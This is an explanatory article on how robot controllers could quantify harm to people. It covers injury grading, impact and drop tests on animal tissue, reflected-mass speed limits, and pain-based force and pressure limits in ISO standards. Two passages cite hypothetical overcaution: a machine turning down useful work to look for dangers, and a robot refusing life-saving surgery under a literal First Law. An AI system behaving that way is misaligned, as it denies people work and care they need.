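# How a robot could represent harm to people: injury, pain and damage in terms a controller can use

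## What a controller needs, and how injury, pain and harm differ

In Isaac Asimov's 1942 science-fiction story "Runaround", the First Law of Robotics is that a robot "may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". Some real robots now hand tools to workers, lift patients or move about in kitchens, and their designers need a rule with roughly the same content. A robot's controller turns sensor readings and goals into motor commands many times a second. It cannot apply Asimov's rule as written, because the sensors supply forces, distances, speeds and images but do not measure harm.

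### The First Law as a specification

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) drew four questions from Asimov's rule: how to formalise harm, how a machine can avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its goals and avoiding harm, and when it should prevent a person from harming herself.

Two examples show why they thought the questions urgent. A construction robot, told to fill a pothole, fills it and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90 percent, deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Each machine carries out its order as given, and the damage comes from a side effect that nobody had told it to consider.

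Weld and Etzioni offered a partial answer, a planner that checks each action against a list of conditions it must not upset, but a person still has to write the list. They made less progress on harm caused by inaction. They warned that a machine with incomplete knowledge of the world might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could perhaps prevent. It would also interfere with people whose goals it did not know. A physical robot can also endanger people by standing still, for example if it freezes while holding a patient above a bed.

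For decades, one obstacle to building Asimov's laws into robots was that the laws are written in English. When asked about doing so in 2009, roboticists objected, "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that the objection no longer holds. A vision-language model, which is trained to take images or video together with text and answer in text, can accept a rule in plain English as part of its instructions.

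A team at Google DeepMind tested the Three Laws, word for word, as rules for judging actions. They described everyday situations based on hospital injury reports, proposed an action in each, and asked two models whether it broke the Laws. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judges in 87.6 percent of cases with the Laws and 89.7 percent without any rules. GPT-4 Turbo agreed in 92.0 percent of cases with the Laws and 90.6 percent without them. The comparison is loose because, without rules, the models answered a different question, whether the action was undesirable. The set also had only 163 human labels, so a gap of two points amounts to three or four answers, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, the Laws probably added little to what the models had already learned about danger.

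The wording of a rule can also lead to harm. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot that follows the First Law so strictly that it refuses to perform life-saving surgery, because the first cut would injure the patient. Their automatic procedure for amending rules softened the ban into an instruction to minimise harm. The new rule is better, but it requires the robot to compare amounts of harm, so the definition of "harm" matters even more.

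### What a controller can use

A controller can act on a number. *AGENTSAFE*, a benchmark for robots that receive hazardous instructions, contains about the simplest formula that would do the job. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) counts an instruction as unsafe if the resulting plan includes at least one action *a* for which

harm(*a*, *x*) > τ*ₓ*

Here *x* is whoever or whatever the action affects, harm(*a*, *x*) is an estimate of how severe the damage to *x* may be, and τ*ₓ* is the threshold for *x*. The formula is in a form a machine can use, but it specifies little until someone defines the harm function.

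Once a designer has such a function, a robot can use its output in several ways. It can treat the output as a limit and take any path on which the predicted force of a collision stays below a threshold. It can treat the output as a penalty, which the planner adds to the time and energy a movement takes before picking the lowest total. Penalties allow finer comparisons than limits do, but a large enough saving in time can then outweigh a bruise. Or the output can trigger a stop, so that the arm halts or backs away whenever a reading exceeds the threshold, whatever the task. Weld and Etzioni faced a similar choice. They noted that a function that ranks every outcome can express more than a set of constraints can, but that in the worst case the machine must examine every possible plan to find the best one. With constraints, it can take any plan that achieves the goal and satisfies them.

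A controller's number for harm must come from something the robot can measure or predict. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can measure how hard the arm is pushing, but not whether a person's bone has cracked. Designers therefore rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm itself, and much of the disagreement about robots and harm is about which proxy is least misleading.

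Sensors cannot determine the threshold for tolerable risk either. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard for machine safety, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm (ISO, 2025). It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Under these definitions, a designer has to weigh a small chance of a broken wrist against a near-certain pinch, and measuring wrists cannot determine how to do so.

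### Before, during and after contact

The controller also needs the number in time to act on it. A robot can forecast harm before contact by estimating what a movement would do to the person in its way. During contact, it can detect harm from a rising force, a cry or a hand that pulls back. Afterwards, people or the robot can assess what harm the contact did.

How useful each of these is depends on speed. After striking someone, an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel another five centimetres in a tenth of a second if nothing stopped it, and twenty-five centimetres if the person took half a second to cry out. Only a forecast helps against a fast, hard blow. Detection can work when a massage robot leans slowly into someone's back, because the pressure builds over seconds and the person can object before it does any damage.

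*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduces a successor to the benchmark of Sermanet and colleagues, tests whether models can identify this deadline. The models watch a video of an accident and name the last moment at which an intervention could have prevented the injury. After that moment, even a perfect detector can only keep the damage from getting worse.

Assessing an injury after it happens cannot prevent it, but can improve later forecasts. Sermanet and colleagues took their injury questions from a United States surveillance system that gathers emergency-department records from about 100 hospitals, covering some 500,000 injuries a year. They used a model to generate, from 338,265 cases from 2023, the situation just before the accident and actions that would make the injury more or less likely. Such records include only injuries bad enough to send someone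 to hospital, so they miss most of the pinches, knocks and bruises that a household robot might cause.

### Injury, nociception, pain and harm

In ordinary speech, "hurt" covers several conditions that a designer has to distinguish. Injury is damage to body tissue or its function, whether or not the person feels it. A doctor can often confirm an injury without asking the patient anything.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the stimulus excites thin nerve fibres, which carry a signal to the spinal cord. From there, the signal can trigger a withdrawal reflex or raise blood pressure without reaching the brain. Pain requires the brain, so nociception can occur without pain, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia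 and the patient's heart rate climbs. Pain can also occur without nociception, and UCSF gives the example of people who feel pain after a stroke. A wristband can easily measure a faster pulse, but the anaesthesia example shows that a faster pulse doesn't always mean the wearer is in pain.

Pain is an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain, or IASP, revised its definition in 2020 for the first time since 1979. Pain, under the new wording, is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage". Six notes go with the definition:

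- Pain is always personal, and biological, psychological and social factors all influence it.
- Pain and nociception are different phenomena, and nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons.
- People learn the concept of pain through their experience of life.
- Others should respect a person's report of an experience as pain.
- Pain usually helps people adapt, but it can also damage their functioning and their social and psychological well-being.
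- Speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain, and inability to communicate does not rule out that a human or an animal feels it.

The last note responds to a criticism of the 1979 definition, which ended with the phrase "or described in terms of such damage" and so appeared to require speech. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told the task force revising the definition that the old one did not separate what it is to be in pain from how to tell that someone is in pain. A robot faces only the second question. Whatever it computes from a voice or a face is evidence about an experience it cannot inspect, and silence, from an infant for instance, is weak evidence that the person is not in pain.

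The task force at first replaced "unpleasant" with "aversive" in the definition of pain, which implied a motive to get away. Critics found "aversive" obscure and hard to translate, and some pointed out that people, including athletes, do not always avoid pain. The task force went back to "unpleasant". If people in pain do not always pull away, a robot cannot treat the absence of withdrawal as proof that a person is comfortable.

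In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage, which IASP has never defined. A patient may be sure that something in her back is damaged while her doctor finds nothing, and under the present wording both positions are valid. Cohen and colleagues would let the observer's findings decide, and would define pain by its association with nociception, which they consider necessary for pain but not sufficient. This contradicts UCSF's stroke example, and they support it with a review that found no convincing case of pain without nociception. Clinicians may settle the dispute either way, but giving the observer the last word looks dangerous as a rule for robots. A doctor has time to examine a patient, while a robot with its arm against someone's shoulder has a few sensors and very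 little time. If the robot discounts a complaint until it finds damage, it will keep pressing, whereas an unnecessary pause usually delays the task by a few seconds.

Harm is the broadest of the four terms and the one people agree on least. It is whatever the robot should avoid doing to a person. ISO's draft standard defines it as "physical injury or damage to health", the same wording as the edition now in force (Warren Forensics, *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). The draft extends the standard to machines that use artificial intelligence, and its catalogue entry, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), lists publication for April 2027. The definition does not mention pain. Whether a sharp pinch that leaves no mark counts as damage to health is a matter of interpretation, but a designer has to decide before choosing a force limit.

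### Four cases

An injection causes a small injury by breaking the skin, and it usually hurts, but the patient is better off for it. A robot absolutely forbidden to cause either injury or pain could not give a vaccine.

Suppose a delivery robot rolls over a man's foot and breaks two bones, but nerve damage has left him with no feeling in that foot. He does not shout, wince or pull away, and he may not notice the injury until he sees the swelling. If the robot relies on people's reactions to detect harm, nothing will trigger it to stop.

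Pain can also occur without a detectable injury. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*, a paper on the World Health Organization's classifications, lists fibromyalgia, chronic low-back pain and chronic migraine among the conditions in which people have pain without demonstrable damage to the body, and notes that pain after an injury can outlast the healing. Raja and colleagues add the example of knee arthritis, in which the damage on a scan often doesn't match the pain the patient reports. Some people with such conditions are hypersensitive to touch that would not bother other people. A robot that helps one of them into a coat may cause severe pain with far less force than it takes to injure someone.

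The last case is a woman on a roller coaster. She screams, screws up her face and clings to the bar, then gets back in the queue. A microphone and a camera would pick up many of the same signals from her as from someone in agony, even though she is neither injured nor in pain.

### Six positions

Researchers and standards bodies have proposed different things to put in the place of harm(*a*, *x*), and the proposals fall into six positions.

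- Harm is physical injury, and the robot keeps its impacts below limits that researchers have learned from impact tests.
- Harm starts at pain onset, the load at which a person first feels pressure as pain, and the robot observes a limit on force and pressure for each part of the body.
- Harm is pain that the robot can read from the person, in words, cries, facial movement, posture or withdrawal.
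- Harm is being worse off than one would have been had the robot done something else.
- Harm is the danger that a trained vision-language model recognises in a scene, often before anyone has touched anyone.
- Harm is the loss of an ability, so that a person can no longer do what she could do before, or, in a related proposal, damage of a kind that the robot can sense in its own body.

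## Harm as physical injury: limits learned from impact tests

According to the first of the six positions, a robot harms a person when it damages her body in a way a doctor could find. The roboticist Sami Haddadin took this view in his monograph *Towards Safe Robots: Approaching Asimov's 1st Law* (2013). He studied what physically happens when a robot hits someone, looked for the factors that cause injury, and designed controllers around them.

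Defining harm as physical injury has practical advantages. Two doctors who look at the same X-ray will usually agree on whether a wrist is broken. A robot that avoids injury also protects people who cannot feel or report pain, such as infants, unconscious patients and the man with no feeling in his foot.

Engineers can also use laboratory tests to reproduce the forces and energies that tear tissue and crack bones, without risk to anyone. Once they know which impacts cause damage, a robot can calculate before it moves whether a collision would cause injury. The calculation uses the robot's mass, speed and shape, and requires no information from the person in its way. After an accident, an investigator can compare the robot's recorded speed with the limit, and check the limit against the injury that occurred.

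### Grading an injury

To set a limit, a designer needs to know how bad an injury is. Car-safety researchers mostly use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 to 6: minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and maximal. People rarely survive a maximal injury. A person's MAIS is their highest score for any single injury, and "MAIS3+" means that at least one injury was serious or worse. The scale mainly reflects the threat to life, so an injury that ruins a hand can score low. It also gives little detail at the lower end, where most knocks from a slow robot arm would fall.

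The AO classes, which come from an association of fracture surgeons, distinguish minor injuries more finely than the AIS does. They grade the soft tissue around a broken bone on separate scales for closed skin (IC), open wounds (IO), muscles and tendons (MT), and nerves and blood vessels (NV). Grade 1 on the IC, MT and NV scales means no injury. A bruise with unbroken skin and no deeper injury is IC2, MT1, NV1. On the AIS, the same bruise would get a 1, as would many small cuts and scrapes.

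### Robots in the crash-test laboratory

Roboticists first borrowed their measures from the car industry. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC. Engineers record the acceleration *a*(*t*) of a dummy's head during a crash, in multiples of gravity (*g*), and calculate

HIC = max { (*t*₂ − *t*₁) · [ (1/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t* ]²·⁵ }

The integral runs from *t*₁ to *t*₂, in seconds, so the square brackets contain the average acceleration over that interval. The maximum is over all intervals up to a set length, which is 36 milliseconds in HIC36. Because of the exponent, a short, violent jolt scores higher than a long, mild one that changes the head's speed by the same amount. A steady 60 *g* for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 418, while 30 *g* for 30 milliseconds gives about 148.

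Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured the HIC for robots. They drove a lightweight research arm into a dummy at the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre, then ran three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, into a simplified head. On the European car-assessment scale, a HIC of 650 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of an injury of AIS 3 or higher, and 1,000 to a 20 percent chance. The robots' scores stayed below 70 at speeds up to 2 metres per second. When the largest robot struck at 3.7 metres per second, the chance of such an injury was 3.6 percent.

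The robot's mass had surprisingly little effect. A human head weighs four or five kilograms, and anything much heavier knocks it away at about the same speed, so the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots had similar HIC scores. Speed matters far more. If the contact behaves like a simple spring, the HIC rises with speed to the power of 2.5, so the score for a blow at 2 metres per second is about a ninetieth of the score at 12 metres per second.

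Haddadin and colleagues concluded that the HIC was the wrong measure for robots. It can make a two-tonne robot at walking pace seem harmless because it measures how violently the whole head moves, and a cheekbone can break without the head moving violently. The contact forces in their tests were in the range that breaks bones in the face and skull. In their simulations, a heavy robot could fracture most of these bones at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, while the frontal bone, behind the forehead, generally withstood impacts at up to about 2 metres per second.

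The robot's mass matters a great deal when the head cannot move away, for example when there is a wall behind it. A force of about 0.66 kilonewtons is enough to break the upper jaw. In simulated impacts with a clamped head at 2 metres per second, the force on the upper jaw was 1.2 kilonewtons for the lightweight arm and 23.6 kilonewtons for the largest robot.

Two other findings influenced later work. The tests showed that padding could soften a fast, rigid blow, but no method of detecting a collision by contact was fast enough to do so. The team also found the industrial robot standard of the time too restrictive and too crude, because it applied the same limits to every robot and every shape. It required a robot working near people to keep its speed to 0.25 metres per second, its power to 80 watts or its static force to 150 newtons.

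### The drop tests of 2012

Robots that work beside people are more likely to bruise or cut them than to give them a serious head injury, and car-safety research provided little information about bruises. For *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2012), including an orthopaedic surgeon, therefore ran about 270 drop tests on abdominal tissue from pigs. They varied the mass and speed of the falling weight and the shape of the part that hit the tissue, then graded the damage using the AO medical classification.

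They then chose a skin contusion, a bruise with no break in the skin, as the worst injury to allow. For each shape, the results gave the highest speed at which a given mass would cause no worse injury.

This scheme does not use force. A force-based controller would have to predict the force of each possible collision and compare it with the force that injures tissue. The force of a collision depends partly on the robot's mass, speed and shape, which the robot can know in advance. It also depends on how thick and stiff the person's tissue is, what lies beneath it and whether the body part can recoil, and the robot would have to guess most of these.

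The same force can also cause very different injuries. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights onto pig claws and recorded the forces. Impacts with a wedge that left only a dent averaged about 500 newtons, and so did impacts with a sharp corner that cut the skin. The forces varied very widely around both averages, so force alone would have been a poor predictor of the wound.

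The 2012 limits leave out force and come directly from observed injuries rather than a theory of how tissue fails, so they apply only to shapes like the ones the team dropped.

### Reflected mass and the speed limit

A falling weight has one mass. A robot arm is harder to describe, because several links move together, the base may be bolted to the floor, and a blow from the elbow is different from a blow from the hand. What matters in a collision is the reflected mass, the mass a person would feel if a given point of the robot struck her while moving in a given direction. For a point moving in the direction *u*, it is

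*m*ᵤ = 1 / (*u*ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*)

The matrix *M* describes the arm's inertia at its joints, and the matrix *J* converts joint speeds into the speed of the chosen point. Both change with the arm's posture. The formula is based on how much the point's speed would change in the direction *u* if someone tapped it sharply in that direction. *J*ᵀ converts the tap into impulses at the joints, *M*⁻¹ converts those impulses into changes in joint speed, and *J* converts those changes into a change in the point's speed. The smaller this final change is for a given tap, the larger the point's reflected mass.

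For example, suppose a uniform 9 kg rod turns on a hinge at one end. If its free end swings into someone, the reflected mass she feels is 3 kg, a third of the rod's mass. If someone pushes the same end straight towards the hinge, it does not move, so the reflected mass in that direction is infinite.

A robot can therefore reduce its reflected mass, its effective mass in a collision, by changing its posture. Kirschner and colleagues worked with a Franka Emika arm that typically has a reflected mass of 3 to 6 kg, and found a posture for a screwdriving task that reduced it to 1.5 kg. A large industrial robot has less scope to do this. The 2,350 kg machine in the earlier crash tests had a reflected mass of 1,870 kg in the direction of the blow.

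With the reflected mass *m* in kilograms, the controller can look up a speed limit. For the larger of the spherical shapes in the drop tests, the limit in metres per second is

*v*_max = 4.7 − 0.3431 *m*

with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 4.5. A robot with a reflected mass of 4 kg may move at 4.7 − 1.37, or about 3.3 metres per second. At 10 kg, it may move at about 1.3. The line falls to zero at 13.7 kg, and without the minimum a heavier robot could not move at all.

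For each part of the robot that might hit someone, the controller calculates the part's reflected mass in its current direction of motion, finds the speed limit for that mass and shape, and slows the arm if the part is moving too fast. The robot can therefore sweep quickly with a light, rounded forearm but must slow down when a sharper part leads.

The limit allows a 4 kg weight to strike a person at 3.3 metres per second, the speed it would reach by falling 56 centimetres, and a 10 kg weight at 1.3 metres per second, the speed it would reach by falling 8 centimetres. It is meant to prevent wounds, but it allows blows that would hurt, such as the 4 kg weight landing on someone's stomach. This is one reason why standards bodies turned to limits based on pain.

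The two impacts also differ in kinetic energy, with about 22 joules in the first and about 8 in the second. A designer who took 22 joules as a general energy limit would let the 10 kg robot move at 2.1 metres per second instead of 1.3. Part of the difference may only reflect fitting a straight line to scattered results, but it is a reason to be careful about replacing mass and speed with a single number.

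Other researchers have built on the method. The Technical University of Munich's page *Injury Biomechanics and Safety* lists a 2018 "Safety Map" that combines injury data and a robot's changing dynamics in one representation. It also lists a 2019 study of what happens when the robot carries a load and a 2022 method for planning movements that are both safe and quick.

### Sharp objects and human hands

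Robots pick up screwdrivers and circuit boards, and the hand is the part of the body they are most likely to hit. Tests with a sphere on a pig's belly don't help much with such collisions. Between 2024 and 2026, Robin Jeanne Kirschner and her colleagues in Munich, including Haddadin, published three sets of tests with sharper shapes: a wedge, the corner of a tetrahedron (which they call an edge) and a thin sheet.

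The first set of tests dealt with clamped fingers, the worst case. Kirschner and colleagues dropped weights 351 times onto pig dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, whose structure resembles that of a human finger, and 117 times onto chicken drumsticks. Avoiding open wounds seemed feasible at impact speeds below 0.5 metres per second, and up to 1 metre per second if the robot and its load were light enough. To check these limits, they had a robot arm drive a screwdriver into pig claws at 0.1 metres per second and a circuit board into them at 0.2. The 29 successful hits left dents but no cuts or broken bones.

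This check shows that the results carry over from a drop rig to a robot arm, but it cannot show that they carry over from pigs to people. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it. Chicken skin, which the team included partly for this reason, was much weaker. The wedge cut it at an average of 93 newtons, compared with 1,279 for pig skin. Chicken is a poor model of a hand in other ways, but if the strength of human skin lies between the two, limits based on pigs may be too high.

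To study hands that are free to move, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, used two pendulums, one representing the robot and the other an arm with a pig's foot tied to it. In 720 tests, causing injury took more than double the mass and speed needed in the clamped tests. Across all speeds up to 2 metres per second, the corner still cut the skin in 54 percent of tests with the lighter of two simulated arms and 63 percent with the heavier one. At speeds up to about 0.5 metres per second, the figures were 0 and 17 percent. The back of the foot withstood more than the claws, and the team calculated that a robot able to tell a hand from a finger could in theory move up to eight times faster if people accept dents in the skin.

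In the latest tests, reported in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,080 glancing impacts at angles of 45 and 70 degrees and expressed the results as kinetic energy. With the heavier simulated arm, they saw no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules for the corner, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. For a robot with a reflected mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2 metres per second. Perpendicular blows caused injury at less than half the energy of glancing ones, so a cautious designer would use the limits for perpendicular blows. The team found no pattern they could interpret in the force readings, possibly because the contacts were so short.

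The threshold for the corner is less certain than it looks because it is almost at the bottom of the range tested. The gentlest impact in the series, 1.43 kg at 1 metre per second, has an energy of about 0.72 joules. Kirschner and colleagues saw a few cuts at their lowest settings and ask for tests at lower energies. They also set the limits in their database at the fifth percentile of the energies that caused injury, so about one in twenty of the recorded injuries happened below the limit.

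They also set a different limit. They sorted injuries by the treatment needed, from S0 (no visible injury) through S1 (first aid) to S4 (fatal), and allowed only S0, which rules out even a paper cut. In their first paper, a bruise counts as S1, so the injury that Haddadin's team accepted in 2012 would exceed this limit. The limits differ because the two teams chose to tolerate different amounts of injury, so on this point the medical definition is less objective than it first seems.

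### Injury-risk curves for cars

A speed limit divides collisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A robot needs probabilities to weigh a likely small injury against an unlikely serious one. Road-safety researchers estimate such probabilities from crash records. They fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, to data on how suddenly each person's speed changed and whether that person was badly hurt.

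Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built such curves into the software that chooses an automated car's path. If road users *A* and *B* collide, with masses *m* and speeds *v*, at an angle α between their directions of travel, the change in *A*'s speed is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) · √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 *v*_A *v*_B cos α)

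The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction means that the lighter one takes most of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, at 10 metres per second, her speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The estimated harm *H* is then

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

*H* is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from United States crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*_area depends on where the impact occurs.

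The planner generates many possible paths and, for each one, calculates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of hitting them by *H*. If at least one path keeps the risk below a set maximum, the planner rejects those that exceed it. It then picks the path with the lowest total score, which includes travel time, comfort and several measures of risk: the average across everyone, how unequally the risk is spread, and the worst injury anyone might suffer, however unlikely.

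In 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, they compared this planner with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the new planner, while those to the car were similar. But the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated accidents was about the same under both planners. The team attributed this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk model.

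A robot arm could use the same equations, with its reflected mass in place of the car's mass, but it would need different coefficients. A curve for MAIS3+ injuries gives the chance of serious injury, so it would largely miss harm such as a broken finger. The planner also deliberately ignores age, because ethics committees and the law in many countries object to treating people differently on such grounds. That may be right for deciding whom to put at risk, but a formula that ignores age will underestimate the harm to an old woman, whose hip breaks more easily than a young man's.

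### Where the data run out

Bruises are hard to study in the pig tests because a bruise is blood leaking into living tissue, and dead tissue has no circulation. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge in both of their 2024 papers that their samples cannot show bruising unambiguously. This is a problem for the 2012 limits, because the worst injury they permit is a bruise. The drop tests can show fairly reliably when the skin begins to tear, but not how bad the bruising would have been in weaker impacts. For someone who takes blood thinners, a large bruise can be a medical problem.

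Dead tissue does not feel pain either. A surgeon dissecting it may find a severed nerve but cannot tell whether an intact nerve would have stopped working, and so could judge a blow harmless when it would leave a living person with a numb fingertip.

The 2012 tests also covered only the abdominal wall, which is soft and a poor guide to injury in an eye, a throat or a shin, where the bone lies just under the skin. Extending the data to fingers took three more studies and over two thousand impacts, and those results have not yet been checked against human tissue.

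A speed limit does little to prevent slow crushing. An arm that is almost straight can push outwards with very large force as it extends, much as a person can by locking her elbows. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that their lightweight arm, moving slowly, could break a clamped upper jaw while still more than 27 centimetres short of full stretch. They suggested keeping the arm away from such postures and stopping it when it detects contact.

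Finally, impact tests measure only injuries caused by collisions. A kitchen robot can hand someone a hot pan or mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, and a robot that lifts patients can strain a shoulder without hitting anything. The definition includes these harms because doctors would call them injuries, but the speed limits don't address them. A care robot could give a patient a pressure sore by holding her in one position all night while staying within every limit in these studies.

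## Harm as the onset of pain: force and pressure limits by body part

Tests on dead tissue can show when skin tears, but not when a blow hurts. A stricter approach sets the robot's limits at the onset of pain. The designer looks up the maximum permitted force and pressure for each part of the body, and the controller keeps any possible contact with a person below those limits.

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for basing limits on pain rather than injury. First, researchers have no accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, partly because collecting them would mean injuring volunteers. Second, people feel pain at lower loads than those that cause mild injury, so a robot that stays below the onset of pain should also avoid injuring them. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in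 *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, estimate that injury, which first appears as bruising or swelling, begins at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. They took this figure from a few early studies, only one of which, a pilot, examined the onset of injury in several people.

### From Yamada's experiments to the standards

The idea goes back to Japanese experiments of the 1990s. In *Human-Robot Contact in the Safeguarding Space*, Yamada and colleagues (1997) proposed letting a robot touch people if the contact stayed within the human pain tolerance limit. Pain tolerance is the most pain a person will bear, which is well above pain onset. The team covered the robot with a soft, energy-absorbing material and, according to the companion paper *Evaluation of Human Pain Tolerance and Its Application* (1997), ran collisions with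 real people in which the forces stayed below the limit. The design also relied on people's reflexes to pull them away from a severe contact while the robot slowed down, which works only if they can feel the contact and have room to move.

DGUV is the umbrella organisation of German accident insurers. According to its page *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its research institute searched the literature for injury data and drew up a first set of limits for impact, clamping and pressure, which appeared in a 2009 recommendation. The insurers then worked with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds.

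Both sets of figures contributed to ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists four ways of running such a robot. The robot can stop while a person is in the workspace, let the person guide it by hand, or adjust its speed to keep its distance. In the fourth, power and force limiting, a moving robot may bump into a worker if the contact stays within the biomechanical limit for the part of the body it touches. ISO noted that it expected the values to change in future editions.

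ISO has since moved much of this material into its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2, and published the new edition in February 2025. According to DGUV, one aim of the revision was to include verified limits. In *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, Vincent and Dossogne trace the methods for testing contact forces to Annex N of the draft.

The limits are still under revision. In February 2025, ISO abandoned a proposal to turn the 2016 specification into a full standard. In June it began a new project, ISO 15066-1, titled *Collaborative Safety*, which includes a part on "biomechanical thresholds and data". The project is at an early stage, and the 2016 specification remains published until something replaces it.

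### Impact and clamping, force and pressure

A robot can hurt someone by hitting them or squeezing them against something. In an impact, the force rises and falls quickly. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a weight was swung into volunteers' arms and thighs, the force peaked after about 30 to 40 milliseconds on average. In clamping, for example when a gripper presses a hand onto a tabletop, the force builds more slowly and stays at its final value if the robot halts, so a robot that has trapped someone has to back off as well as stop.

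People can tolerate more force in a brief impact than in sustained clamping. ISO sets its impact limits at twice its clamping limits. Behrens and colleagues measured both and found that the ratio of impact to clamping limits averaged 1.8 for a broad, soft contact and 2.8 for a small, hard one. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 5.6 across the body, so doubling is reasonable on average but inaccurate for some body parts.

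The limits cover both force and pressure because the same push hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. In the 2024 trial, a wedge with a rounded edge caused pain in the upper arm at lower forces than a cylinder did. For a contact area *A*, a pressure limit *p*_max implies a force limit

*F*_max = *A* · *p*_max

if the pressure is even. Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 110 newtons and 100 newtons per square centimetre for an impact on the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder and upper arm. With an even pressure, the force limit would apply to contacts larger than 1.1 square centimetres and the pressure limit to smaller ones. In practice the pressure peaks near the edges of a hard object, so the pressure limit would often apply to larger contacts too.

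### From a force limit to a speed limit

A controller can command a speed more easily than it can predict a force, so designers convert one into the other. The usual method treats the tissue as a spring of stiffness *k*, in newtons per metre. Suppose part of a robot with reflected mass *m*_R hits a body part of mass *m*_H at a relative speed *v*. The energy available to compress the tissue is ½*μv*², where *μ* is the reduced mass:

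*μ* = *m*_R *m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H)

At the deepest point of the compression, *x*, the spring holds all of this energy, so ½*kx*² = ½*μv*². The force at that point is *F* = *kx*. Substituting for *x* gives *F* = *v*√(*μk*), so the highest speed that respects the limit is

*v*_max = *F*_max / √(*μk*)

If the body part cannot move, *m*_H is in effect infinite and *μ* equals the robot's reflected mass.

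The equipment that Behrens and colleagues used supplies numbers for an example. Their pendulum weighed 6.5 kg in some tests and 16.5 kg in others, which is about the range of reflected masses for robots of this kind. It struck the volunteer with a foam disc 30 millimetres across, whose stiffness works out at about 17,200 newtons per metre. Suppose the arm behind the foam is fixed and rigid, so that only the foam gives way. With the 110-newton limit for the deltoid,

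*v*_max = 110 / √(6.5 × 17,200) ≈ 0.33 metres per second

For the 16.5 kg weight, the speed limit is 0.21 metres per second. Real flesh is also soft, which lowers the overall stiffness, and an arm that is free to swing lowers the reduced mass. Either effect would allow a higher speed. If a freely swinging arm had an effective mass of 6.5 kg, the first limit would rise to 0.47 metres per second.

The choice of force limit matters just as much. ISO/TS 15066 allows 300 newtons for an impact on the deltoid, which would raise the first speed from 0.33 to 0.90 metres per second. The drop-test formula for avoiding anything worse than a bruise would let a rounded 6.5 kg part move at about 2.5 metres per second. That formula came from a different part of the body and a different shape, but the gap is this large mostly because the formula is meant to prevent wounds rather than pain.

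The model is a simplification, since real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy. Behrens and colleagues report that other researchers have nonetheless found its force estimates good. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, a robot may move faster towards softer parts of the body. Where pressure is the limiting factor, the model's permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area, so replacing a narrow edge with a broad face can double the speed without changing the software.

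### Testing volunteers

ISO's pressure limits come from the Mainz study, in which Melia and colleagues tested 100 people at 29 places on the body. They slowly pressed a metal block, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, into each place until the person felt pain, and recorded the peak pressure. ISO's force limits come from a survey of older literature, which is weaker evidence, and the specification treats them as preliminary.

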